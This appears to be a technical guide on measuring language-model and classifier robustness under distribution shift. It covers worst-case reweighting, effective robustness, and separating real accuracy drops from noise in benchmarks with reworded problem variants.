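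Small groups also make the result unreliable. If the original test has 200 problems, 40 are longer ones, and Model E fails 16 of these. Four more wrong answers would raise the error rate on longer problems from 40% to 50% and k from 0.25 to 0.375. Namkoong and colleagues prove a related result for losses with no upper limit. As the limit on acceptable loss rises, the estimate depends increasingly on rare cases with large losses, and beyond a certain point every estimation method needs much more data.

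### Problems that are not in the test

Reweighting cannot show how a model would do on a type of problem that the test leaves out. Any mix that contains a new type has infinite KL divergence, so the inequality holds whatever the model does. Long and colleagues object to KL and similar measures for this reason, and prefer Wasserstein distance because it also covers cases outside the data.

Covering unseen cases requires an assumption about the loss on them. With total variation, the cautious assumption is that the model fails every problem of a new type, which raises Model E's k to 0.85. This value mostly reflects the assumption, since nobody has tested the model on the new type.

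Changes within a type cause the same difficulty. If pupils start to misspell their one-step problems, the mix of types stays at 50/30/20 and the distance is zero, but the error rate may rise. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) cites evidence that models that perform well on a new mix can still fail on corrupted data, and it proposes a measure of the smallest harmful shift that covers both changes in the mix and corruption of the data.

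A simpler remedy is to test the model on variants and add each one as a new type with a starting share of zero. If Model E fails 50% of longer problems with typos, including that type raises k under total variation from 0.25 to 0.35. The worst case then covers every mix of the tested conditions, but it still excludes conditions that nobody has tested.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

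Model E's k of 0.25 comes from a mix made up entirely of longer problems, which no school would set. If the school is sure that longer problems will never exceed 40% of the mix, it can exclude every mix above that limit. The mix that determines k is then 60% two-step and 40% longer problems, with an average error of 22%, and k falls to 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. The smallest harmful shift stays at 0.19, because the mix that produces it has only 39% longer problems. Because this one reasonable restriction reduces k by more than four fifths, a report should state which mixes it allowed.

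Gupta and Rothenhäusler also warn that considering every possible shift can be very conservative. They offer a directional s-value, which lets the distribution of one chosen variable change but keeps the distribution of the other variables given that one fixed. They tried it on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have nearly the same fitted line but look very different when plotted. For the first set, the s-value of the line's slope is 0.465 if any shift is allowed and 0 if only the distribution of the horizontal values may change, which means that no change in the horizontal values alone could bring the slope to zero.

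The best measure also depends on what the user knows about the coming shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare training methods based on the two approaches. The method that fixes the shift size does better when the size is known and the direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. By analogy, a school that expects about a tenth of its problems to change could use the worst error at a distance of 0.1, which is 17% for Model E.

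### How reweighting changes model rankings

Comparing the worst case with random weightings shows how unusual it is. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested now-historical models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they recalculated every model's score under 100,000 different sets of random problem weights.

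On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%. One of these was ANLI, a set of 1,200 problems in which a model must judge whether a statement follows from a passage. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings. On the fourth benchmark, a set of news articles to summarize, scores varied by up to 3% and almost no pair of models swapped places.

These changes are small for shifts of this size. With 1,200 problems, random weights of this kind are typically at a total variation distance of about 0.37 from equal weights. They usually move an accuracy score by only about a point, because they seldom favor the problems a model fails. The worst weighting at the same distance could lower the score by 37 points.

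The swaps on ANLI also don't show that one group of users would be better off with the first model and another group with the second. Statisticians use random weights like these to estimate chance variation in an average, a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. So a swap in half of the weightings means the top two models were practically tied on this test.

Weights that follow a benchmark's structure better reflect real differences in use. Siska and colleagues grouped problems that the same models tended to solve or fail. When they reweighted the problems within these groups, or kept only one typical problem from each, some models moved as many as five places in the ranking.

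The problems in such a group need not share a topic. On ANLI, Siska and colleagues found no link between how similar two problems were in meaning and how similarly models did on them, but they did find one when they compared the explanations people had written for why a system got each problem wrong. Several of these explanations involved arithmetic, including one for a problem about a tennis score and another for a problem about an ice hockey team's record. Evaluators who grouped problems by sport would separate these two and could miss that models struggle with the arithmetic in both.

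## Adjusting for a model's ordinary accuracy

Strong models often lose fewer points than weaker ones when the problems change, simply because they are better at the task. Effective robustness is meant to remove that advantage by comparing each model's score on the changed problems with the score predicted from other models' results, given its accuracy on the original problems.

### Why the clean score predicts the shifted score

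A variant requires most of the same skills as its seed problem. A model that gets better at subtraction will calculate Mia's change correctly more often whether she buys pens or pencils, so its clean and shifted scores rise together. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* reports a strong positive correlation between performance and robustness in current language models.

In theory, a model's score on a new mix of problems need not track its clean score closely. The classical guarantee is that accuracy can change by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes. At a distance of 0.3, a model with a clean score of 80% could score anything from 50% to 100% on the new mix.

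The scores of real models were far more regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They compared scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with scores on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set. Once both scores were on a suitable scale, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in the new scores among 1,060 models. Decades-old methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer, or on more of the data, moved it along the same line.

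If language models follow such a line, a raw drop mostly reflects the model's position on the line. The table uses an invented line: shifted log-odds = 0.9 × clean log-odds − 0.5.

| Clean score | Shifted score on the line | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 points |
| 70% | 56.5% | 13.5 points |
| 90% | 81.4% | 8.6 points |
| 99% | 97.4% | 1.6 points |

All four models do exactly as well as their clean scores predict, yet one drop is more than eight times another.

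### Calculating effective robustness

The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect reference models. They should be ordinary models with a wide range of clean scores, all tested on the same clean and shifted problems.
2. Transform both scores of each model to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)).
3. Fit a straight line to the transformed scores, with the clean score on the horizontal axis.
4. Use the line to predict the shifted log-odds of the model under study, and convert the prediction back to a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).
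5. Subtract the predicted score from the model's real shifted score.

Step 2 is needed because a straight line drawn through percentages would eventually pass 0% or 100%, while log-odds have no limits. Miller and colleagues mostly used a closely related transformation, the probit, and found that either transformation brought the models much closer to a line than raw percentages did.

Suppose Model A falls from 90% on the clean test to 84% on the shifted test, and Model B falls from 70% to 60%. Model A's clean log-odds are 2.20, so the invented line predicts shifted log-odds of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.5 = 1.48, or an accuracy of 81.4%. For Model B, the same calculation gives 0.26, or 56.5%.

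| | Clean score | Shifted score | Drop | Predicted score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 81.4% | +2.6 points |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 56.5% | +3.5 points |

Model B has the larger drop and the higher effective robustness, because models that start at 70% usually lose even more than it did.

Model B ranks ahead of Model A only if the subtraction comes after the conversion back to percentages. In log-odds, Model A is 0.18 above the line and Model B is 0.14 above it, so subtracting before converting would put Model A ahead. The order changes because a percentage point gained near 90% is a larger change in log-odds than one gained near 60%. Taori and colleagues, who introduced effective robustness in 2020, subtract in percentage points, and anyone who subtracts in log-odds should say so. It is safer not to rank two models that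 are this close.

### What the adjustment found in image classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested whether special training methods made image classifiers more robust. They fitted their line to 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and compared other models with it. Most of the special methods brought little or no effective robustness on newly collected photographs. When a method raised the shifted score, it usually also raised the clean score by enough to explain the gain.

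The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, though their results varied. One was 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below it.

A model can also rise above the line when both its clean and shifted scores fall. Some classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test that used the worst of several neighboring video frames. But among those with one common design, the training had lowered shifted scores by an average of 8.5 points. Their clean scores had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower shifted scores.

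Taori and colleagues therefore report a second number, relative robustness, which is the shifted score with the special training minus the shifted score without it. A training method is useful only if both numbers are positive.

### Question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to more than 350 language models, all now historical. The clean test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 shifted tests included questions about Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots. Scores measured how much a model's answer overlapped with the correct one. The reference models were all fine-tuned (trained further) on the full SQuAD training set.

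A model's size and general design made little difference to its effective robustness, and two training methods meant to improve robustness did not help. The models well above the line were mostly those given no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-style models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, reduced their effective robustness.

This result is of limited use for choosing a model, because the best fine-tuned model and the best model that learned from examples in the prompt had similar scores on the shifted tests. They differed mainly on SQuAD, where the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher. Choosing the prompted model for its higher effective robustness would therefore bring no gain on questions like those in the shifted tests, and would lower accuracy on questions like those in SQuAD.

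The line also varied between tests. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, higher SQuAD scores came with smaller gains than on other tests, and most of the models without fine-tuning lost their advantage. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly only above a SQuAD score of about 70. Averaging the 15 tests before fitting one line hides these differences.

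### When the clean test suits only some models

The models without fine-tuning may have been above the line because SQuAD was unfamiliar to them. In an invented example of this effect, Model H learned mainly from contest problems and Model J mainly from homework problems. Both score 73.5% on a shifted test, and the invented line above applies whichever clean test is used.

| | Contest score | Homework score | Effective robustness, contest as clean test | Effective robustness, homework as clean test |
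|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 90% | 70% | −7.9 points | +17.0 points |
| Model J | 70% | 90% | +17.0 points | −7.9 points |

Each model looks robust when the clean test is the one it did not prepare for.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real image classifiers. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, while the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was made from YFCC.

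Their solution is to use one clean test for each source of training data and fit a plane instead of a line:

predicted shifted log-odds = *a* × (log-odds on the first clean test) + *b* × (log-odds on the second) + *c*

The fit determines *a*, *b* and *c*. With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.5, the plane predicts 73.5% for both Model H and Model J, and neither has any effective robustness.

The difference was large when Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted tests.

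| Training data | ImageNet as the only clean test | Two clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (37 models) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION (14 models) | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| A mixture of both (56 models) | +3.32 | +0.16 |

The plane also gave more accurate predictions. On ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, the average size of the prediction error fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

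Training data may still affect robustness despite these results. A model that does unusually well on the LAION test has probably learned from LAION, so the second clean score partly identifies the training data. If learning from LAION helps a model recognize cartoons, the plane's prediction will include that benefit, and the effective robustness will still be near zero. The benefit matters to someone who needs to classify cartoons, even if the plane predicts it.

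*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) kept ImageNet as the only clean test for this kind of model. It reported effective robustness alongside the retained fraction, and the two measures led to similar conclusions about which models were robust. Using ImageNet as the only clean test is sensible if the question is how well a model's ImageNet performance carries over to new images, but it does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of familiar data.

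### Why no clean test is certain for language models

As Shi and colleagues point out, their method requires full knowledge of each model's training data, so it does not directly apply to most leading language models, whose makers keep that data private. For these models, evaluators can't be sure that a benchmark resembles the training data or that a "shifted" test is new to the model.

Leaked benchmark problems can make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose a model would normally score 70% on the seed problems and 56.5% on the variants, which puts it exactly on the invented line. If memorized answers raise its seed score to 80% but leave its variant score unchanged, the line predicts 67.9% on the variants, and the model appears 11.4 points less robust than expected. If the reference models have memorized the same problems, the line moves down too, and the leak may not show in the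 result.

Differences in preparation also weaken the link between one language benchmark and another. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If ties are ignored, two benchmarks with that level of agreement put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. A line fitted between two such benchmarks would leave large errors that have little to do with robustness. The method is better suited to seed problems and their variants, which are much closer to each other than two separate benchmarks are.

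The proposed fix is to fine-tune every model on a benchmark's own training data before testing it. Every model would then have trained on data like the benchmark's unshifted test set, which would give language models the common baseline that effective robustness requires. But evaluators need to be able to train the models, and the public doesn't use the fine-tuned copies.

### Choosing the reference models

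For image classifiers, an "ordinary" model can be one trained only on the standard training set. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used 78 such models to measure the benefit of pre-training (learning from a large general collection before training on the task). None of their 55 pre-trained models was more than 1.80 points above the line on ImageNet-V2, a close copy of the ImageNet test, but some were far above it on sketches of the same kinds of object.

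Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of shift. Pre-training seems to help with inputs unlike anything in the task's training data, such as sketches, but it does not seem to correct for misleading patterns in that data. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors, a pre-trained model may still learn to treat a sofa as evidence of a cat.

Language models have no comparable reference group, because all of them are pre-trained on broad collections of text. The reference group might instead be every open-weight model released in the past year. Effective robustness would then mean doing better than those models, rather than better than a model with no special advantage. A model's effective robustness would also change as new models joined the group.

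Published scores show how much the choice can matter. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned seven language models from two open-weight families, OPT from 2022 and the newer OLMo 2. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. The models learned from a few examples in a data set called SNLI, and the researchers also tested them on seven other data sets. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 98.0% on SNLI and 84.1% on MNLI, which draws on more varied text. Fitting lines to the average scores in the paper gives these results for that model:

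| Models used to fit the line | Predicted MNLI score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| The four OPT models | 93.5% | −9.4 points |
| The six other models | 89.5% | −5.4 points |
| All seven, including the model itself | 87.1% | −3.0 points |

The last row breaks the rule that a model should not help to set its own standard, and its line has moved toward the model being judged. In the first row, the OPT models all scored between 94.2% and 96.1% on SNLI, so the line must be extrapolated well beyond their scores to reach 98.0%. For an OLMo 2 model that scored 80.4% on SNLI, the same line predicts 38.5% on MNLI, below the 50% expected from guessing. Seven models are also too few for a serious estimate, and the largest model's MNLI score varied by about 5 points between training runs.

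A published value should come with a list of the reference models, the range of their clean scores and a measure of how well the fit matches their scores. On multiple-choice tests, correcting the clean and shifted scores for guessing before taking log-odds prevents predictions below the guessing rate, but it requires leaving out models that score at or below that rate.

### Whether the result carries over to other shifts

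Boglioni and colleagues asked whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted test also does so on others. They tested copies of each model saved at many points during fine-tuning. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve to predict the shifted score from the clean score, then recorded how far each copy was above or below it. This measures effective robustness using a model's own earlier and later versions as the reference group, so the model's size cannot affect the comparison.

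They found no consistent pattern. Copies of one model that did better than expected on one test tended to do so on another, but for a different model, results on the same two tests could be negatively related. The relationship was no stronger in larger models.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. Several OPT models scored close to 50%, the guessing rate, on three or more of the tests, and small differences between such scores mean little. The study also covers only one kind of task, and the researchers could not establish whether the models' pre-training data included the tests. Still, the study gives no support for calling a language model "robust" in general because it is above the line on one test. A published value of effective robustness should name the kind of change tested, such as typos.

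### When one line does not fit

For some shifts, a line fitted to models' clean and shifted scores is little help in predicting how a new model will do. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumors in tissue images, using samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Among models with a clean score of 95%, shifted scores ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

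*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites results from BOSS, a set of language tests, on which the relationship between clean and shifted scores could be a straight line, several separate straight segments, or a V shape. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher clean scores do worse after the shift.

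Choosing problems because a particular model fails them can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a classifier called ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet scores than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on this set, while scores rose steeply among models better than ResNet-50. Word-problem variants selected by searching for one model's failures could produce the same bend. Evaluators should plot the points before trusting any line, and use randomly chosen variants when calculating effective robustness.

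A good fit across a whole test can also hide groups of examples on which the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted tests for groups on which models with higher clean scores did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test, even though the test as a whole showed the usual upward trend. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although their average results there were good.

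Because the method searches for reversals, it shows their possible size rather than their typical size. The practical remedy is to fit a separate line for each type of problem that has enough examples. A language model might be above the line for word problems overall but well below it for word problems with fractions.

### Above the line and still failing

Effective robustness does not show whether a model is accurate enough to use. Model B is 3.5 points above the invented line, but it fails 40% of the shifted problems, while Model A fails 16%. A school choosing between them should take Model A. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method raised a model's accuracy on shifted problems beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

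## Telling a real drop from noise

A model that scores 80% on the seed problems and 72% on their variants may not be fragile. With other problems, another run or another rewording, it might have lost 2 points, or 14. An index therefore needs a margin of error, and calculating a good one requires the result for every problem as well as the two overall scores.

### Where the noise comes from

The first cause of noise is having few problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger collection. Another draw would contain a few more easy or hard problems. On 30 problems, the length of one year's AIME, a score of 50% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 9 percentage points.

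Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and the variation from drawing particular problems "data noise". Averaging many answers to each problem reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. Data noise matters only for generalizing beyond the problems in the test, which almost everyone who uses a shift index wants to do.

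The choice of variants also adds noise, because one harmless rewording can make a model fail on different problems than another does. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 tasks that required calling the right software functions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.7% when they removed surplus spaces from the requests and 81.7% when they put neutral labels around them. The published averages and spreads imply that 32 of the 750 paired results (4.3%) differed between these two wordings, with 20 favoring the labels and 12 favoring the removed spaces. Two runs with identical wording differed on about 1.3% of results.

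### Pairing each seed problem with its variant

Suppose a model answers 100 seed problems and one variant of each, with these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Seed wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Twelve right answers became wrong and four wrong ones became right, so the drop is 8 points. The standard error of the drop depends on how many pairs flipped:

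paired standard error = √((share of pairs that flipped − drop²) / number of pairs)

Here that is √((0.16 − 0.08²) / 100), or about 3.9 points. Someone who had only the two scores would have to treat them as results from unrelated sets of problems:

unpaired standard error = √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 100)

This gives about 6.0 points. The paired figure is smaller because a problem that is hard in its original wording usually stays hard after rewording. If results on seeds and variants had been unrelated, about 37 pairs would have flipped instead of 16.

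A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With pairing, the interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a loss of 15.7, so it just excludes zero, while without pairing it runs from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 19.8.

The evidence is still weak. If the rewording had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 16 flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 in about 8% of experiments. That is above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. The calculation is called a sign test, and because it is exact, it is safer than the interval when there are few flips.

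Detecting smaller drops takes many more problems. If 16% of pairs flip, evaluators need about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 4 points. Many of the sets described earlier have far fewer seed problems. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has 100 templates.

Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing the two models' results on each problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods should reduce the detectable difference by a similar amount when comparing one model's results on seeds and variants, provided that the same problems tend to be hard in both versions.

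### Running the unchanged problems again

Some of the 16 flips might have happened without any rewording. A model with an 80% chance of solving a problem gets different results on two runs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Evaluators can measure this variation, called the noise floor, by giving the model the seed problems a second time and counting the flips.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a study of how further training changes a model's behavior, uses the same check, called a null test. Two samples of answers from the same unchanged model should show no average difference. If they do differ on average, something is wrong with the measurement.

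The noise floor affects drops and flip rates differently. Random gains and losses tend to cancel in a drop, so reruns show its margin of error but don't provide a baseline to subtract from it. A flip rate counts every change, so noise keeps it above zero even when the rewording has no effect. If rerunning the 100 seed problems produced 10 flips, the 16 flips on the variants would be only 6 more than expected from chance.

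Giving the model each problem several times makes both measures more precise. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. Two answers per problem instead of one cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the data noise remains. After the first few answers, adding problems is usually a better use of money.

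Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise without extra computation. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. Chen and colleagues found that over ten runs at this setting, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks ever changed result, depending on the model. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature solely to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model under test. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. It would average 67% at the ordinary temperature and 75% at zero, where it always gives its likelier answer. Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of a rewording. If an edit lowers the chance of a right answer from 51% to 49%, the result changes from always right to always wrong.

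When an edit targets one feature, repeating the original wording gives only a lower bound on the noise, because any rewording can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. These rates are too close to show that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

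### Several variants of one seed problem

Ten variants of each seed problem give less than ten times as much evidence as one variant. A model that misinterprets "change" in the problem about Mia's pens will probably fail most versions of that problem.

Suppose each of the 100 seed problems above has ten variants, and all ten always give the same result. The drop is still 8 points. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but the correct figure is still 3.9, because the test contains only 100 distinct problems. In practice, variants of the same problem sometimes give different results, so the correct standard error usually lies between 1.2 and 3.9 points.

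Miller reports a similar effect in MGSM, which contains 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

The remedy is to treat the seed problem as the unit, as Kaplan does with questions that each come in six paraphrases. The bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data, works like this:

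1. Draw as many seed problems as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the variants and repeated answers of every seed problem drawn.
3. Recalculate the whole index.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

For a simple drop, it is enough to subtract the variants' average result from the seed's average for each seed problem, then calculate an ordinary standard error from those differences. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios, slopes and collapse points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has routines for paired and grouped comparisons.

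When ten variants are compared with a single answer to their seed problem, a chance failure on a seed that the model usually solves also affects all ten comparisons. It is therefore sensible to collect about as many answers to each seed problem as to all its variants together.

### Flips that cancel

In the worked example, the number of answers that flipped was twice the net drop in correct answers. If eight had flipped from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, the same number would have flipped with no drop at all. Something similar happened with *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits. When it swapped easily confused words, every tested model's average score stayed almost the same, yet about fifty of each model's answers changed.

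Researchers also count flips in different ways. Suppose that in 6 of the 16 pairs where the model was wrong both times, it gave two different wrong answers. The same 100 pairs then give four numbers:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Net drop | 8 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 12 |
| Flips in either direction | 16 |
| All changed answers, including wrong to wrong | 22 |

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) uses the broadest count, which includes every changed answer. Under one kind of edit, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. More of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another.

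In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) count only right answers that became wrong. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K problems by either replacing the characters' names or rewriting numbers in another format, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". Three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 answered at temperature zero.

| | All 677 pairs | New names (341 pairs) | New number format (336 pairs) |
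|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Readers cannot calculate drops in accuracy from these rates, because the paper gives neither the clean scores nor the number of wrong answers that became right. Mistral-7B's overall accuracy could have fallen by as much as 45.1 points, but it would have risen if the model had solved every variant of the problems it originally failed.

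The paper's result on number formats is clearer. Changing the format turned a right answer wrong in 63.1% of the pairs. A wrong answer could have become right in at most the other 36.9%, so accuracy fell by at least 26 points. A drop that large from writing out a dollar sign is surprising enough to justify rereading the answers by hand. The paper doesn't report rerunning the original problems, but at temperature zero, variation between runs would probably explain only a small part of the changed answers.

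### The Illusion of Robustness

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured changes that cancel each other out and built a noise floor into the experiment. They placed long strings of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. Eight models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten different strings.

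For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the share of right answers without the strings from the share with them. They then calculated three quantities:

- The average change keeps the signs, so gains and losses cancel.
- Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the tenth of questions that suffered most.

The last two measures would be above zero even if the added strings had no effect. When a model has a 50% chance of solving a question, random variation alone makes its scores on two batches of 20 answers differ by about 12.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 1,000 times using only the answers given without added text, and subtracted the average result from the measured values. The table shows some of the corrected figures, in percentage points. GPQA is a set of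 graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Clean score | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro would have made it look perfectly robust, although it lost almost 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Correcting for noise also matters. Before correction, GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro was nearly the same as gpt-oss-120b's on GPQA, at 6.5 and 6.6 points. Subtracting the noise floors left 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 and only 1.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

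The questions affected differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, while the correlation between two halves of the same model's answers ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. The changes were therefore largely real, but evaluators could not have found a common list of fragile questions to remove.

Few users begin a request with pages of nonsense, but random web pages and earlier questions and answers also made GPT-5.4 unstable. When GPT-4.1 worked through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4, so the figures in the table probably overstate the problem for people who leave reasoning on.

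### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the problems. Their benchmark applies 15 perturbations in four groups. They checked the riskiest edits and found that nearly all preserved the meaning. The table shows the edit with the largest drop in each group, including the two Llama 3.1 8B losses mentioned earlier. The drops are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

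| Group | Largest drop | Model and edit |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 9.4 points | Llama 3.1 8B, runs of extra spaces |
| Padding | 21.6 points | Llama 3.1 8B, quotation marks |
| Added material | 14.8 points | Llama 3.1 8B, a persona |
| Paraphrase | 5.7 points | GPT-5, new sentence structure |

With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.3 points, from 76.7% to 49.4%. This is the largest of many measured drops, and picking the largest favors results inflated by chance. Chance can hardly explain a loss of 20 points, but it could explain much of a "largest drop" of half a point.

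To divide the variation, Romanou and colleagues make a table with a row for each problem and a column for each wording, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the problems' average scores + average variance within a problem

The first part of the variance reflects difficulty, and the second reflects wording. In the example with 100 pairs, the overall average is 76%, so the total variance is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Each of the 16 flipped pairs has a variance of 0.25 and the other pairs have none, so the second part is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Wording therefore accounts for 22% of the variance.

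The wording share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as an effect of wording. A high share can also come from questions that the model never knew how to answer, since a model that is guessing may change its guess with every rewording. A share of one half therefore doesn't mean that wording caused half of the errors.

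Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. A single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two nearly tied models swapped places, and they do not report how often a fresh sample of questions would have changed the order. The more informative rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, which left the order mostly intact, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks.

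### Seed problems chosen because a model solved them

Some of the problems that a model solves are lucky successes, so part of a solved-only drop is due to chance.

Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40. On the first run, it solves about 80, including 20 of the uncertain ones. If evaluators keep only those 80 and give them to the model again unchanged, it solves the same 60 and about 10 of the 20 uncertain ones, or 87.5%. That is a drop of 12.5 points from the first run's 100%, although the problems are the same. Keeping only the 20 failed problems would instead produce an apparent gain, because the model would solve about half of them on its second try.

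The remedy is to choose the seed problems from one run and take the clean score from a new one. In this example, the new clean score is 87.5%, so a variant score of 87.5% correctly gives a drop of zero. In Barker and colleagues' numeric-remapping study, any lucky successes among the problems GPT-OSS had solved would have inflated its reported drop in the same way.

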